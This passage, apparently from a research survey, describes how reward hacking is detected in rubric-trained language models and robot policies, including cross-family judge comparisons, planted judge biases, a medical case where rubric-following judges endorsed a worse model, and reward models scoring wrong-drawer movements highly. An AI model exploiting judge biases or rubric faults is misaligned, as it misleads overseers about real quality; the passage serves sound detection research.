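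Researchers already look for reward exploitation in language models trained on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the policy's answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and tracks the gap between the two scores. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead build known biases into the judge. This lets them see when a policy starts to exploit those biases and test whether an automatic monitor finds that point in the training logs.

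This kind of monitoring catches a policy that has adapted to the quirks of one judge, but it can miss a fault in the criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a medical experiment in which strong judges that followed the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Judges of the same class that compared answers without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. A panel that shared the rubric would have confirmed an improvement that the other judges did not find.

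RoboReward would be a poor independent check on a policy trained with Robometer in the drawer task, because it also gives high scores for moving the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues found this failure by measuring how far each drawer moved, which neither reward model receives as input, and by counting wrong-object failures separately from other failures.
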